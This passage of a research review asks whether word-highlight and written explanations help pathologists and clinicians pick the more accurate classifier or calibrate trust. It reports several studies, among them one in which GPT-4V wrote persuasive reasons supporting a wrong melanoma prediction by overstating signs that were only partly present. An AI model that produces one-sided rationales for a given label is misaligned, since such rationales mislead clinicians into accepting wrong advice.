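Differences between two explanations can also be meaningless. Explanations of Zafar and colleagues' equivalent text classifiers often marked different words. *Signal or noise?* compared networks trained on heart traces that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. Explanation methods also give different results for the same prediction. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*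 (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the typical rank correlation between methods was below 0.5.

Words that usually occur together make this worse. If "carcinoma" and "malignant" appear in mostly the same reports, one classifier may rely mainly on "carcinoma" and an equally accurate one mainly on "malignant". A pathologist who preferred one of these classifiers because of the word it relied on would be judging by a difference unrelated to accuracy. No single ranking of the two words by importance can be right for both classifiers, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, builds a general proof on this kind of conflict.

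### When explanations do expose a flaw

Explanations sometimes expose a bad model. Most people rejected the flawed newsgroup classifier, and up to 95% of choices were right when the alternative was a model that just returned the last word of the question. A reasonable objection to the argument above is that a department mainly needs protection from classifiers this bad, and that choosing the better of two decent ones matters less.

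This reply is right about flaws that people can recognise from the marked words, but even a large flaw can be hard to recognise. The worse model in Im and colleagues' study had a very large flaw, since it had learned to detect the wrong kinds of vehicle, but neither of the standard methods significantly helped people choose between the models. People probably don't see a highlighted car as an absurd reason for a model to report a bus.

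People can also miss a flaw because it doesn't appear in the reports they read. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the newsgroup training posts, so six random posts would include it at least once about 77% of the time. If a classifier relied on a laboratory's name that occurred in 2% of reports, ten random reports would include it 18% of the time. Choosing the reports by submodular pick should improve these odds for common cues but may still miss rare ones.

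Explanations are also redundant if the predictions alone reveal the flaw. For example, a few answers would expose the flaw in the model that returned the last word of the question. The newsgroup classifier is a better argument for explanations, because its flaw didn't show in its predictions on held-out posts.

An odd word in an explanation is a reason to suspect a classifier, but not proof that it is less accurate. "Posting" and "problems" both look like bad reasons for a label, but only "Posting" made its classifier worse on new texts. To tell whether an odd word is a problem, a department would need to check some of its own labelled reports to see whether the word goes with the right label.

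## Do pathologists and other experts gain more from explanations than lay users?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web found no controlled study in which pathologists used explanations to choose between two text classifiers, and results from students and crowd workers don't show how pathologists would do. A pathologist knows which words in a report ought to matter, so she might learn more from explanations than a lay reader would. But she can also check most labels by reading the report, so explanations might add little.

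The idea of such a test is not new. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017) describes how data scientists and medical experts can use explanations to diagnose a model's decisions, and leaves comparing several models to future work. The studies closest to such a test have either asked clinicians which explanations they like or analysed the classifiers without consulting clinicians.

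### Words that only an expert can judge

Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, applied LIME to a classifier that identifies the cancer site in reports for US registries. When the classifier correctly recognised breast cancer, "o'clock" was among the words LIME marked most often. Pathologists describe the position of a breast tumour as if the breast were a clock face, so the word is good evidence for the label. A crowd worker who didn't know this might find the word absurd and reject a sound classifier.

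Another common word was "sentinel", which refers to the first lymph node a tumour is likely to spread to. Surgeons often remove this node in breast cancer, but also in melanoma. A pathologist would know that the word is decent but not conclusive evidence for breast cancer, while a lay reader would have no opinion.

But pathologists don't fully agree on what counts as a good reason. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025), three pathologists chose the concepts, such as "enlarged nuclei", that they considered relevant in tissue images. On average, two pathologists chose only two or three of the same concepts. The model's top five concepts overlapped with the pathologists' choices about as much. If pathologists disagree this much about text too, two of them could look at the same explanations and prefer different classifiers.

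### Pathologists using SKET X

The study closest to the missing experiment is *SKET X* (Giachelle, Marchesin and Silvello, 2023), which tested a tool of the same name. The tool explains the output of SKET, a program that uses hand-written rules and trained models to extract findings such as "mild colon dysplasia" from pathology reports. It highlights the relevant words in the report and draws a diagram of the rules they triggered. Each rule checks whether particular terms are present or absent. For the rule-based part of SKET, the explanation records what the program did rather than estimating it, as LIME does.

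Nine pathologists and other experts watched two instructional videos, used SKET X to analyse reports, and answered multiple-choice questions about the results. Giachelle and colleagues checked these answers against the correct ones, so the study tested the participants' understanding as well as their opinions. Almost all of them understood how to use the tool to explain SKET's output. They also filled in a standard usability questionnaire, on which SKET X scored 66.7 out of 100, a result the researchers call "quite good".

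These results show that experts can learn to read this kind of explanation, but not that they became better at noticing SKET's mistakes, because the questions were about what SKET had done, not whether it was right.

SKET X has a tab for comparing two runs side by side, with different models or settings. A department could use it to choose between two versions, but the study did not test whether anyone could pick the better one. That might be hard to do from a few reports, because SKET makes few errors. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images classification with deep learning* gives SKET a weighted F1 score above 0.944 on each of three collections of reports. The errors were mostly in long reports that mention family history, past examinations and other details unrelated to the label. Such reports are a small minority, so a pathologist looking at a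 few ordinary ones would probably see two good versions of SKET behave identically.

### What registry developers learned from explanations

Explanations have helped developers of registry classifiers understand the errors their classifiers make. The classifier in *Why I'm not Answering* can abstain, leaving a report for a person to label. Dhaubhadel and colleagues trained and tested it on about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. A version that labeled every report identified the correct cancer site in 92.0% of test reports. The abstaining version abstained on 24.5% of them and correctly labeled 98.8% of the rest.

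To find out why the classifier abstained, the researchers ran LIME on 320 abstentions and 320 correct answers for each of three cancers. The word "breast" appeared in 64% of the breast cancer reports on which the classifier abstained, so these reports often named the site. The word stem "metast" was more revealing. Of the 171 such reports that contained it, LIME marked it in 154, and in 109 of those it counted towards abstaining. Registries record where a cancer started, but a report on a tumour that has spread may mainly describe another organ. A pathologist would consider this a sensible reason to abstain.

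Dhaubhadel and colleagues also report that LIME's scores distinguished abstentions from correct answers far better than the presence of a word did. Part of that advantage comes from how they compared the two. For correct answers, LIME scored words for or against breast cancer, but for abstentions it scored them for or against abstaining. One would therefore expect the score for "breast" to change from positive to negative regardless of what else LIME found.

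LIME was also slow, needing more than 100,000 altered copies of a report before the scores were stable. For a newer classifier, the registry researchers therefore multiplied each input number by its gradient, which takes a second or two per report. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) used this method to study why the classifier performed so poorly on histology, the type of tumour. There are 599 types, and the classifier had to abstain on 79% of reports to reach the 97% accuracy the registries require.

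Because reading thousands of marked-up reports by hand was impractical, the researchers added up each word's scores within a report, for about 13,000 reports, and plotted reports with similar scores close together. The plots suggested four sources of error. Some reports contained evidence for two tumour types, and others contained too little for any. The classifier also treats tumour types as unrelated even when they overlap; non-small cell carcinoma, for example, includes squamous cell carcinoma. Finally, some labels did not match the text. The classifier correctly labelled one report's description as "ductal carcinoma", but the registry's label was "mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma", probably because the registrar had also used other documents.

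That last kind of error would interest a pathologist comparing classifiers A and B, because it makes a good classifier look worse than it is. But these problems lie largely in the reports, labels and categories, so two classifiers trained on the same data would probably share them. Knowing about them would not help her much to choose between A and B.

The plots also showed the classifier correctly answering "ductal carcinoma" for breast cancer reports that contained none of the words "ductal", "lobular" or "mixed". Ductal carcinoma accounts for 73% of the breast cancer reports in the study, so it is a good guess when nothing else is known. A pathologist who saw no proper evidence marked in the plots might rate the classifier lower, even though such guesses raise its accuracy.

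In both studies, only researchers developing the classifier interpreted the explanations. Neither study measured how well end users could judge the classifier. Dhaubhadel and colleagues say they have not yet shown that their method leads to a better classifier.

Martina and colleagues built explanations into one version of their Tuscan classifier to help registry staff with manual coding. This version calculates how important the words around each position in the text are for each tumour site, and bases its prediction on the result. They rejected another version that relied on attention, the weights a network gives to different words when it combines them, because the explanations were "not satisfactory". For the version they kept, they measured accuracy and agreement with the original classifier, neither of which measures anyone's judgement.

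### The text that experts would highlight

Pathologists could find the more accurate classifier by choosing the one whose marked words match their own reasons, but only if those reasons are related to accuracy. A study of 128,649 reports from New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah offers some evidence on this, though the reasons came from registry specialists rather than pathologists. When the specialists disagreed with the site an earlier program had suggested, they entered the correct one and highlighted the text that supported it. The average highlight was 14 words, about 4% of the report.

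In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a transformer on different parts of these reports, then tested them on 22,012 others. One was a standard model, and the other had an extra attention mechanism that weighs phrases as well as words.

| Training text | Accuracy of the standard version | Accuracy of the phrase version |
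|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Reports with the highlights removed | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Full reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Full reports and highlights | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Full reports and as many extra reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

Removing the text that specialists considered decisive made almost no difference to accuracy. One likely reason is that reports repeat information. If a specialist highlights "invasive carcinoma of the left breast" in the diagnosis, the specimen description will probably still mention the breast. The highlights mattered slightly more for rare cancer sites, since removing them lowered the macro-F1 score, which gives every site equal weight, by 0.014 for the standard version and 0.018 for the phrase version. The low accuracy with highlights alone is less informative, because those models learned from fragments of about a dozen words and then had to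 classify full reports.

A classifier can therefore be accurate without using the evidence an expert would look for first. If an explanation marked "left breast" in the specimen description but not the diagnosis, a pathologist might distrust the classifier, even if it were as accurate as one whose explanation marked the diagnosis.

Metzner and colleagues also compared the specialists' highlights with the words that the phrase version gave the most attention. The two overlapped more when the prediction was right. This modestly supports relying on expert judgement, because a pathologist who sees sensible words marked has some reason to believe the label. However, she could usually have checked the label by reading the report.

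The overlap was a poorer guide to which model was better. The model trained with added highlights had the greatest overlap. The model trained with extra reports instead had about the same overlap in attention to single words but less in attention to phrases, and it was, if anything, more accurate (90.8% against 90.4%, a difference that could be due to chance). An expert who compared the two by their marked phrases would tend to pick the model trained on highlights, without gaining accuracy. This expert is hypothetical, because the study measured only the models. Attention scores are also a disputed form of explanation, as Metzner and colleagues acknowledge.

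### What clinicians say they prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 American clinicians, of whom about 78% were nurses and 9% were doctors. They showed the clinicians four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts from intensive-care admission notes whether a patient will die in hospital. The explanations were LIME, attention highlights, notes from similar patients, and reasons written by GPT-4.

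Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons and twelve preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention highlights first, and 21 people complained that the highlighted words had little to do with the outcome. Several objected to words like "of" and "with", but noticing those takes no clinical training. Other comments did draw on clinical knowledge, as when fourteen participants said LIME's words matched their own thinking and one approved of "intubated" and "unresponsive".

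The most popular explanation had the weakest connection to the model. GPT-4 received the note and another model's prediction, and had to give three reasons for the predicted outcome and three against it. It could have done the same for a much worse model's prediction, so a clinician comparing two models by such reasons would mostly be judging GPT-4's medical knowledge.

Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand for obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This is reasonable in a survey about formats, but it removes the mistakes that experts would be best placed to catch. The model's micro-F1 score, which for a task like this normally equals its accuracy, was 87.9%, while 89.6% of the patients in the test data survived. Predicting survival for every patient would therefore have been right slightly more often, though it would have missed every death. The survey asked whether explanations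 were understandable, reasonable and useful, and respondents could answer favourably without noticing this weakness in the model.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey that is apparently still a preprint, comes closer to measuring behaviour. Its participants were 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. The model used measurements such as heart rate, not text, to predict whether a ward patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants saw three kinds of explanation for each of five patients. Attributions, computed with integrated gradients, scored each measurement's contribution to the prediction. Counterfactuals showed which changes would have lowered the predicted risk, and rules listed conditions that were enough to keep it high.

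Participants agreed most strongly that attributions increased their trust in the model (0.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules). They also said attributions were the easiest to understand. About 77% wanted to see only the few most important measurements.

In the behavioural part, participants ranked the five measurements that best indicated a patient's risk and could revise the ranking after each explanation. They changed an average of 0.81 positions after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. Brown and colleagues had no correct ranking to compare the answers with, so they go too far in concluding that explanations can improve clinicians' decisions by drawing attention to important measurements. Dropping a good indicator after an explanation would have counted as influence just as much as dropping a bad one.

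The trust scores also don't show how explanations would affect trust in a worse model, because more trust was appropriate in every case, as in the ACD experiment's trust ranking. All five cases came from patients the model had placed at high risk, with some measurements altered to raise the risk further, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk. Brown and colleagues warn that explanations have led to poorer decisions when the prediction was wrong.

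In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI in clinical practice?*, participants, most of them pathologists, evaluated several explanation methods for tissue images in a simulation of software for Gleason grading, which rates how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. They preferred GC++. The researchers noticed that participants knew little about AI systems and even less about explanation methods, and they recommend more education. *The Explainability Paradox*, another study of images, focuses on the dilemmas developers face when designing explanations for pathologists. Giachelle and colleagues cite it for the finding that pathologists clearly prefer visual explanations. Hou and Wang's clinicians mostly preferred text, so experts' preferences may depend on the material and on their job. We can't tell from these preferences which explanation would help experts find the more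 accurate classifier.

### A more realistic test with fraud analysts

Even an experiment that measures professionals' decisions can mislead if it simplifies their work too much. In one experiment, fraud analysts reviewing suspicious online shopping payments decided more accurately when they saw a model's score with an explanation than when they saw the score alone. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues then removed several simplifications from the design to make it closer to the analysts' real job. In results presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, they found no evidence that the explanations helped.

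The analysts were deciding about payments, not choosing between models, so the result does not apply directly to a pathology department. But the surveys of clinicians resemble real work much less than the earlier fraud experiment did. The clinicians saw a few selected cases, and missing a mistake had no consequences. A good result for explanations in such a survey is weak evidence until someone repeats it with ordinary reports, including ones with errors.

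### When an expert can check the label herself

Explanations could add less for experts than for lay users, even if experts understand them much better. A pathologist who reads a report usually knows whether it describes cancer, so she can see when a classifier gets it wrong without an explanation that marks the important words. By reading enough reports, she can count both classifiers' errors. A lay person can't do this with pathology reports and might have to rely on the marked words alone.

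Explanations might still save a pathologist some reading. If classifier B misses a tumour and the explanation marks "negative" in "margins negative", she learns the likely cause of an error she had already spotted. She knows roughly how many reports contain that phrase from her daily work, so she could estimate how often B will make the same mistake. Without the explanation, she would need to read many more reports. A crowd worker shown the same explanation would not know how common the phrase is. This is probably the best argument that experts have more to gain, but it depends on the explanation being faithful, and none of the studies above tested whether pathologists can make such estimates.

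Some registry labels can't be determined from the report alone. Dhaubhadel and colleagues quote the US coding rules for a lung cancer that a pathologist describes as non-small cell carcinoma "consistent with" a specific type, such as adenocarcinoma. The registrar should record adenocarcinoma only if a physician has confirmed it or the patient is being treated for it, and otherwise should record non-small cell carcinoma. The report may contain neither fact. If a classifier labeled such a report "adenocarcinoma", the explanation would probably mark that word in the text, and a pathologist would find this a convincing reason for the label even though the label may be wrong.

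## Do explanations make clinicians' trust follow the accuracy of the software?

Mostly they don't. When researchers measured acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, explanations usually made little difference or led people to accept more of both. They helped in some experiments, mainly where wrong advice came with a visibly poor explanation. Most of this work is on medical images rather than reports, and none of the studies asked clinicians to pick the more accurate of two models.

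### Accepting more advice, or accepting better advice

Trust calibration is the match between people's reliance on a system and its accuracy. People over-rely on a system when they accept its incorrect outputs and under-rely on it when they reject its correct ones. To measure either, researchers have to know which outputs were correct and count how often people accepted the correct and incorrect ones.

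In an invented example, a registrar checks 100 labels from a classifier that sorts reports into "cancer" and "no cancer" with 80% accuracy. She accepts each label or switches it to the other one. She does this first without explanations, then on a similar batch with explanations of type X, and then on another similar batch with explanations of type Y.

| | No explanation | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|---|
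| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 60 (75%) | 68 (85%) | 64 (80%) |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) |
| All labels accepted | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| Reports she ends up labelling correctly | 72 | 78 | 80 |

Type X raises her acceptance of right and wrong labels by ten percentage points each. She trusts the classifier more but is no better at telling its right labels from its wrong ones. Her accuracy still rises, from 72% to 78%, because most of the labels she newly accepts are right. If the classifier were 40% accurate, the same change in acceptance would lower her accuracy from 66% to 64%.

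Type Y is the explanation that improves calibration, because the clinician accepts more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones. The total she accepts stays at 68, so a researcher who measured only how often she agreed with the classifier would find no effect.

A study can't distinguish X from Y if it reports only trust, as with the ranking in the ACD experiment, or only how accurate people were with a good model's help.

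### Word highlights and a text classifier's mistakes

The experiment closest to our registrar's task used a text classifier and highlighted words. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), 480 Mechanical Turk workers read comments by Wikipedia editors. Another group had already said whether each comment was toxic. The workers guessed what share of that group had called it toxic, choosing from four ranges (under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and over 75%).

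The task had six versions, with 80 people in each, and everyone read 48 comments. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the classifier got wrong, so it was right on only 37.5% of the 48. Because the classifier was usually wrong on these comments, highlights could not raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with it more.

| What people saw besides the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the classifier | Seconds per comment |
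|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and the most toxic passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

People who saw only the comment, without the classifier's prediction, matched the classifier 43.2% of the time. Seeing the prediction raised this by about ten points. It also raised people's accuracy on comments the classifier got right and lowered it on those it got wrong. None of the highlights changed agreement or accuracy significantly. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, so a large benefit from the highlights is unlikely.

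The keywords came from a separate, much simpler classifier that always treats certain words as toxic, so they did not necessarily match the prediction beside them. People did about as well with these keywords as with highlights from the classifier itself. They may have used the highlights to read faster rather than to judge the classifier. But the comparison is weak, because about half the comments had little or no highlighting in any version.

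The highlights changed which mistakes people made. When people saw highlights without a prediction, the share of toxic comments they missed rose from 27.6% to 35.3%, and the share of false alarms fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. The classifier usually highlighted nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and people seem to have paid less attention to text without highlights. This could be dangerous in a pathology department. If the software marks only evidence for cancer, it will mark nothing in a report where it has missed a tumour, and a hurried reader may pass over that report.

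Pathologists would probably catch more wrong labels than these workers did, because a pathology report usually states the diagnosis. The workers had to judge how other people would react to a rude comment, which is a matter of opinion.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the largest of these trials with clinicians, tested whether explanations protect them from a model that systematically makes the same kind of error. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

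The clinicians worked in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read nine descriptions. HealthDay News (2023) reports that two came without AI input, to measure how accurate the clinicians were by themselves. Six came with a prediction, some from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models.

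Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4% higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. It was 11.3% lower with the biased predictions, and explanations did not significantly reduce this drop. Clinicians who recognised the bias could have ignored the predictions and done about as well as they did alone, so many clinicians must have followed the biased predictions.

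This study is stronger evidence about our department's problem than an experiment in which a single model makes occasional mistakes, because it compares how people respond to a good model and a bad one. The clinicians did not adjust their reliance enough to avoid being misled by the bad model. Two differences limit how far this result applies to pathology software. The explanations were image-based, and a highlighted patch of an X-ray may be harder to judge than a highlighted word. Six predictions are also very few for noticing a pattern of errors.

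### Written reasons persuade people whether or not the advice is right

Software increasingly explains its predictions in sentences. These are easier to read than a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. Clinicians often prefer written explanations, but they also seem more likely to rely too much on the software when its explanations are written.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once*, tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays. For each one, the software suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. In each block of 20 X-rays, the suggestions came with a heatmap, a written explanation, both or neither.

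Averaged over all the X-rays, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. When the suggestion was wrong, though, people with only written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both.

Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was. An explanation can accurately describe a shadow at the base of the lung but give the wrong disease as its cause. People were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a written explanation that was mostly factually correct than when it came with no explanation.

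*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found the same pattern among lay people. It was first released as a preprint and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The 623 participants had no medical training and were asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the AI, which misclassified two of them. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images.

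| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as type X did with our registrar. Written explanations did best overall because the AI was right in five cases out of six. If people had responded in the same way to an AI with an accuracy below about 58%, written explanations would have been worse than the prediction alone.

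GPT-4V wrote its explanations to fit the classifier's prediction. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the prediction by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs. More often, it cited a real warning sign that was only partly present or hard to see. A lay person cannot judge how much asymmetry suggests a melanoma.

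### Were the doctors really more resistant?

In the same study, 153 primary care doctors did a harder task. They looked at photographs of many skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a firewall.

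The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the doctors' first diagnosis, made without the AI, was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had very little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaced a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have followed bad advice without changing the accuracy score.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. They found more deferential participants among 320 medical students who did the doctors' task than among the doctors. But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right would get two difficult cases wrong 78% of the time, and could then count as deferential. The comparison with students suggests that experience helps, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from judging the AI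 better and how much from knowing more dermatology.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. In the preprint, their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 points with a written explanation, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

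One result does favour written explanations. Doctors' confidence in their diagnoses tracked their accuracy better with written explanations than without any AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). This is useful, but it concerns the doctors' trust in themselves and does not show whether they would have trusted a worse AI less.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards. Among doctors given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Final accuracy was about the same either way.

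### What a review of 51 studies found

The wider literature on medical images is more favourable to explanations, except on the question of wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved diagnostic decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured them.

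Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one study that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had chosen for being wrong.

Some of the improvements in decisions may also come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. The review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could also be due to practice, since the heatmap always came last. Ud Din and colleagues cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect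 on decisions, but almost all of it came from the prediction, and a reader who didn't see the 87.7% figure would credit the explanation instead.

Only one study in the review tested explanations during real clinical work. It introduced an AI with heatmaps into an emergency department, and the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses even though the model was highly accurate. Explanations can neither help people who ignore the software nor cause them to over-rely on it.

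The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. The counts of positive results are therefore weak evidence that explanations help.

### When explanations helped

Some experiments have found benefits. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

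Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists work out when GPT-4 was wrong. They also counted how often radiologists accepted the advice, so we can check that conclusion.

| Form of advice | Accepted when diagnosis and explanation were right | When the diagnosis was right but the explanation wrong | When both were wrong |
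|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists were much more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from the list of five. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they accepted it 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong and 63% of the time if the explanation was right. The rates were 31% and 25% for wrong advice with little or no explanation. The researchers suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so people stop considering anything else.

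But step-by-step reasoning did no better than almost no explanation at getting radiologists to reject wrong diagnoses. When the explanation was also wrong, they accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning and 30.6% without it. The main difference is that with step-by-step reasoning they accepted more correct diagnoses despite faulty explanations. That is a benefit, but it is little evidence that they checked the reasoning closely. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

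GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of the cases right instead of 75%. This difference could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness (p = 0.016), but it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this restriction also removed the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

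*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) found that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions, by 2.8 points compared with AI without explanations. This is good evidence that explanations have a modest benefit, because the comparison was with plain AI rather than no AI. But the gain doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice or only accepted more right advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reported that explanations using text and marked image regions increased dermatologists' trust compared with plain AI, but an increase in trust doesn't show that trust followed the AI's accuracy.

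### What set the helpful explanations apart

The clearest evidence comes from the X-ray study, where explanations helped when their quality matched the quality of the advice. This meant that correct suggestions came with factually correct explanations and wrong suggestions with poor ones. In those cases, people who saw both a heatmap and a written explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw neither. When the quality did not match, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Heatmaps with written explanations lowered it by 3.9 points, though this could be chance (p = 0.06).

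Our registrar's 100 labels show why the match matters. If the explanation looks poor for half of the 20 wrong labels and a tenth of the 80 right ones, she will see 18 poor explanations, and 10 of those labels will be wrong. A poor explanation is then a good reason to read the report again. If the explanation instead looks poor for a fifth of the wrong labels and a fifth of the right ones, she will see 20 poor explanations, and only four of those labels will be wrong. That is the same proportion as in the whole batch, so the explanations don't help her choose which labels to check.

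A language model that writes reasons for a label it is given is likely to produce the second situation, because it can find something to say for almost any label. Kayser and colleagues' software also wrote each explanation to fit a finding it had already predicted. The radiologists still rated its explanations much lower when the prediction was wrong, so the explanations contained signs of the error. People made little use of these signs when they had only the text. A heatmap beside the text let them check it. If the text described the left lung and the heatmap highlighted the right, for example, one of the two had to be wrong.

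The two studies in the review that reduced reliance on wrong predictions were designed to do so. One used "frictional" AI, which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, and the other used "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting cases as opposing lawyers would. One of them also raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. A one-sided explanation encourages readers to agree with a label, and adding the case against the label at least gives them a reason to disagree.

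With word highlights on pathology reports, how closely clinicians' trust follows accuracy probably depends on the kind of error the classifier makes. If it labels a skin biopsy report "breast cancer" because of the word "breast", the highlighted word is visibly weak evidence. But if it labels "history of carcinoma, no evidence of recurrence" as "cancer" and highlights "carcinoma", the highlight looks the same as it would for a correct label.

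### From judging advice to choosing a classifier

Clinicians who follow a biased model despite its explanations seem unlikely to rank two models well using similar explanations. This is an inference, because the biased-model trial measured diagnoses and did not have participants compare models. Choosing between models could be easier, because two explanations side by side might reveal a contrast that nobody would notice in one model alone. A person whose only job is to compare software may also examine the explanations more critically than a clinician busy with a diagnosis.

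Kayser and colleagues told participants in the X-ray study that each type of explanation came from a different AI model, although the same classifier produced all the suggestions and was equally accurate in every version. Participants ranked the models by preference rather than accuracy. The model with written explanations got the best average rank and the model with heatmaps the worst, just behind the one with no explanations. Participants also judged the model with heatmaps to be, on average, 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations. If the vendor of classifier A supplied fluent sentences and the vendor of classifier B supplied heatmaps, a department might well prefer A because of its written explanations.

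Even well-calibrated trust would not easily reveal a small difference in accuracy. Suppose our registrar checks labels from A, which is 96% accurate, and B, which is 93% accurate. With the helpful explanations of type Y, she rejects 20% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones. She would therefore reject about 22% of A's labels and 24% of B's. Most of those rejections would be mistakes, because nearly all the labels are right. She would have to check more than 4,000 labels from each classifier to distinguish that gap clearly from chance, compared with nearly 14,000 without explanations.

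## What must clinical software explain by law?

None of the main US or EU rules requires clinical software to mark the words that led to a result. Most call for developers to describe the whole system, often with accuracy figures, and a few entitle someone to reasons for a single output. The rules that apply depend on the software's purpose. A classifier that codes pathology reports for a registry falls outside nearly all of them, but the same program may be a medical device if it alerts clinicians to cancer.

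### United States: explanation as an exemption

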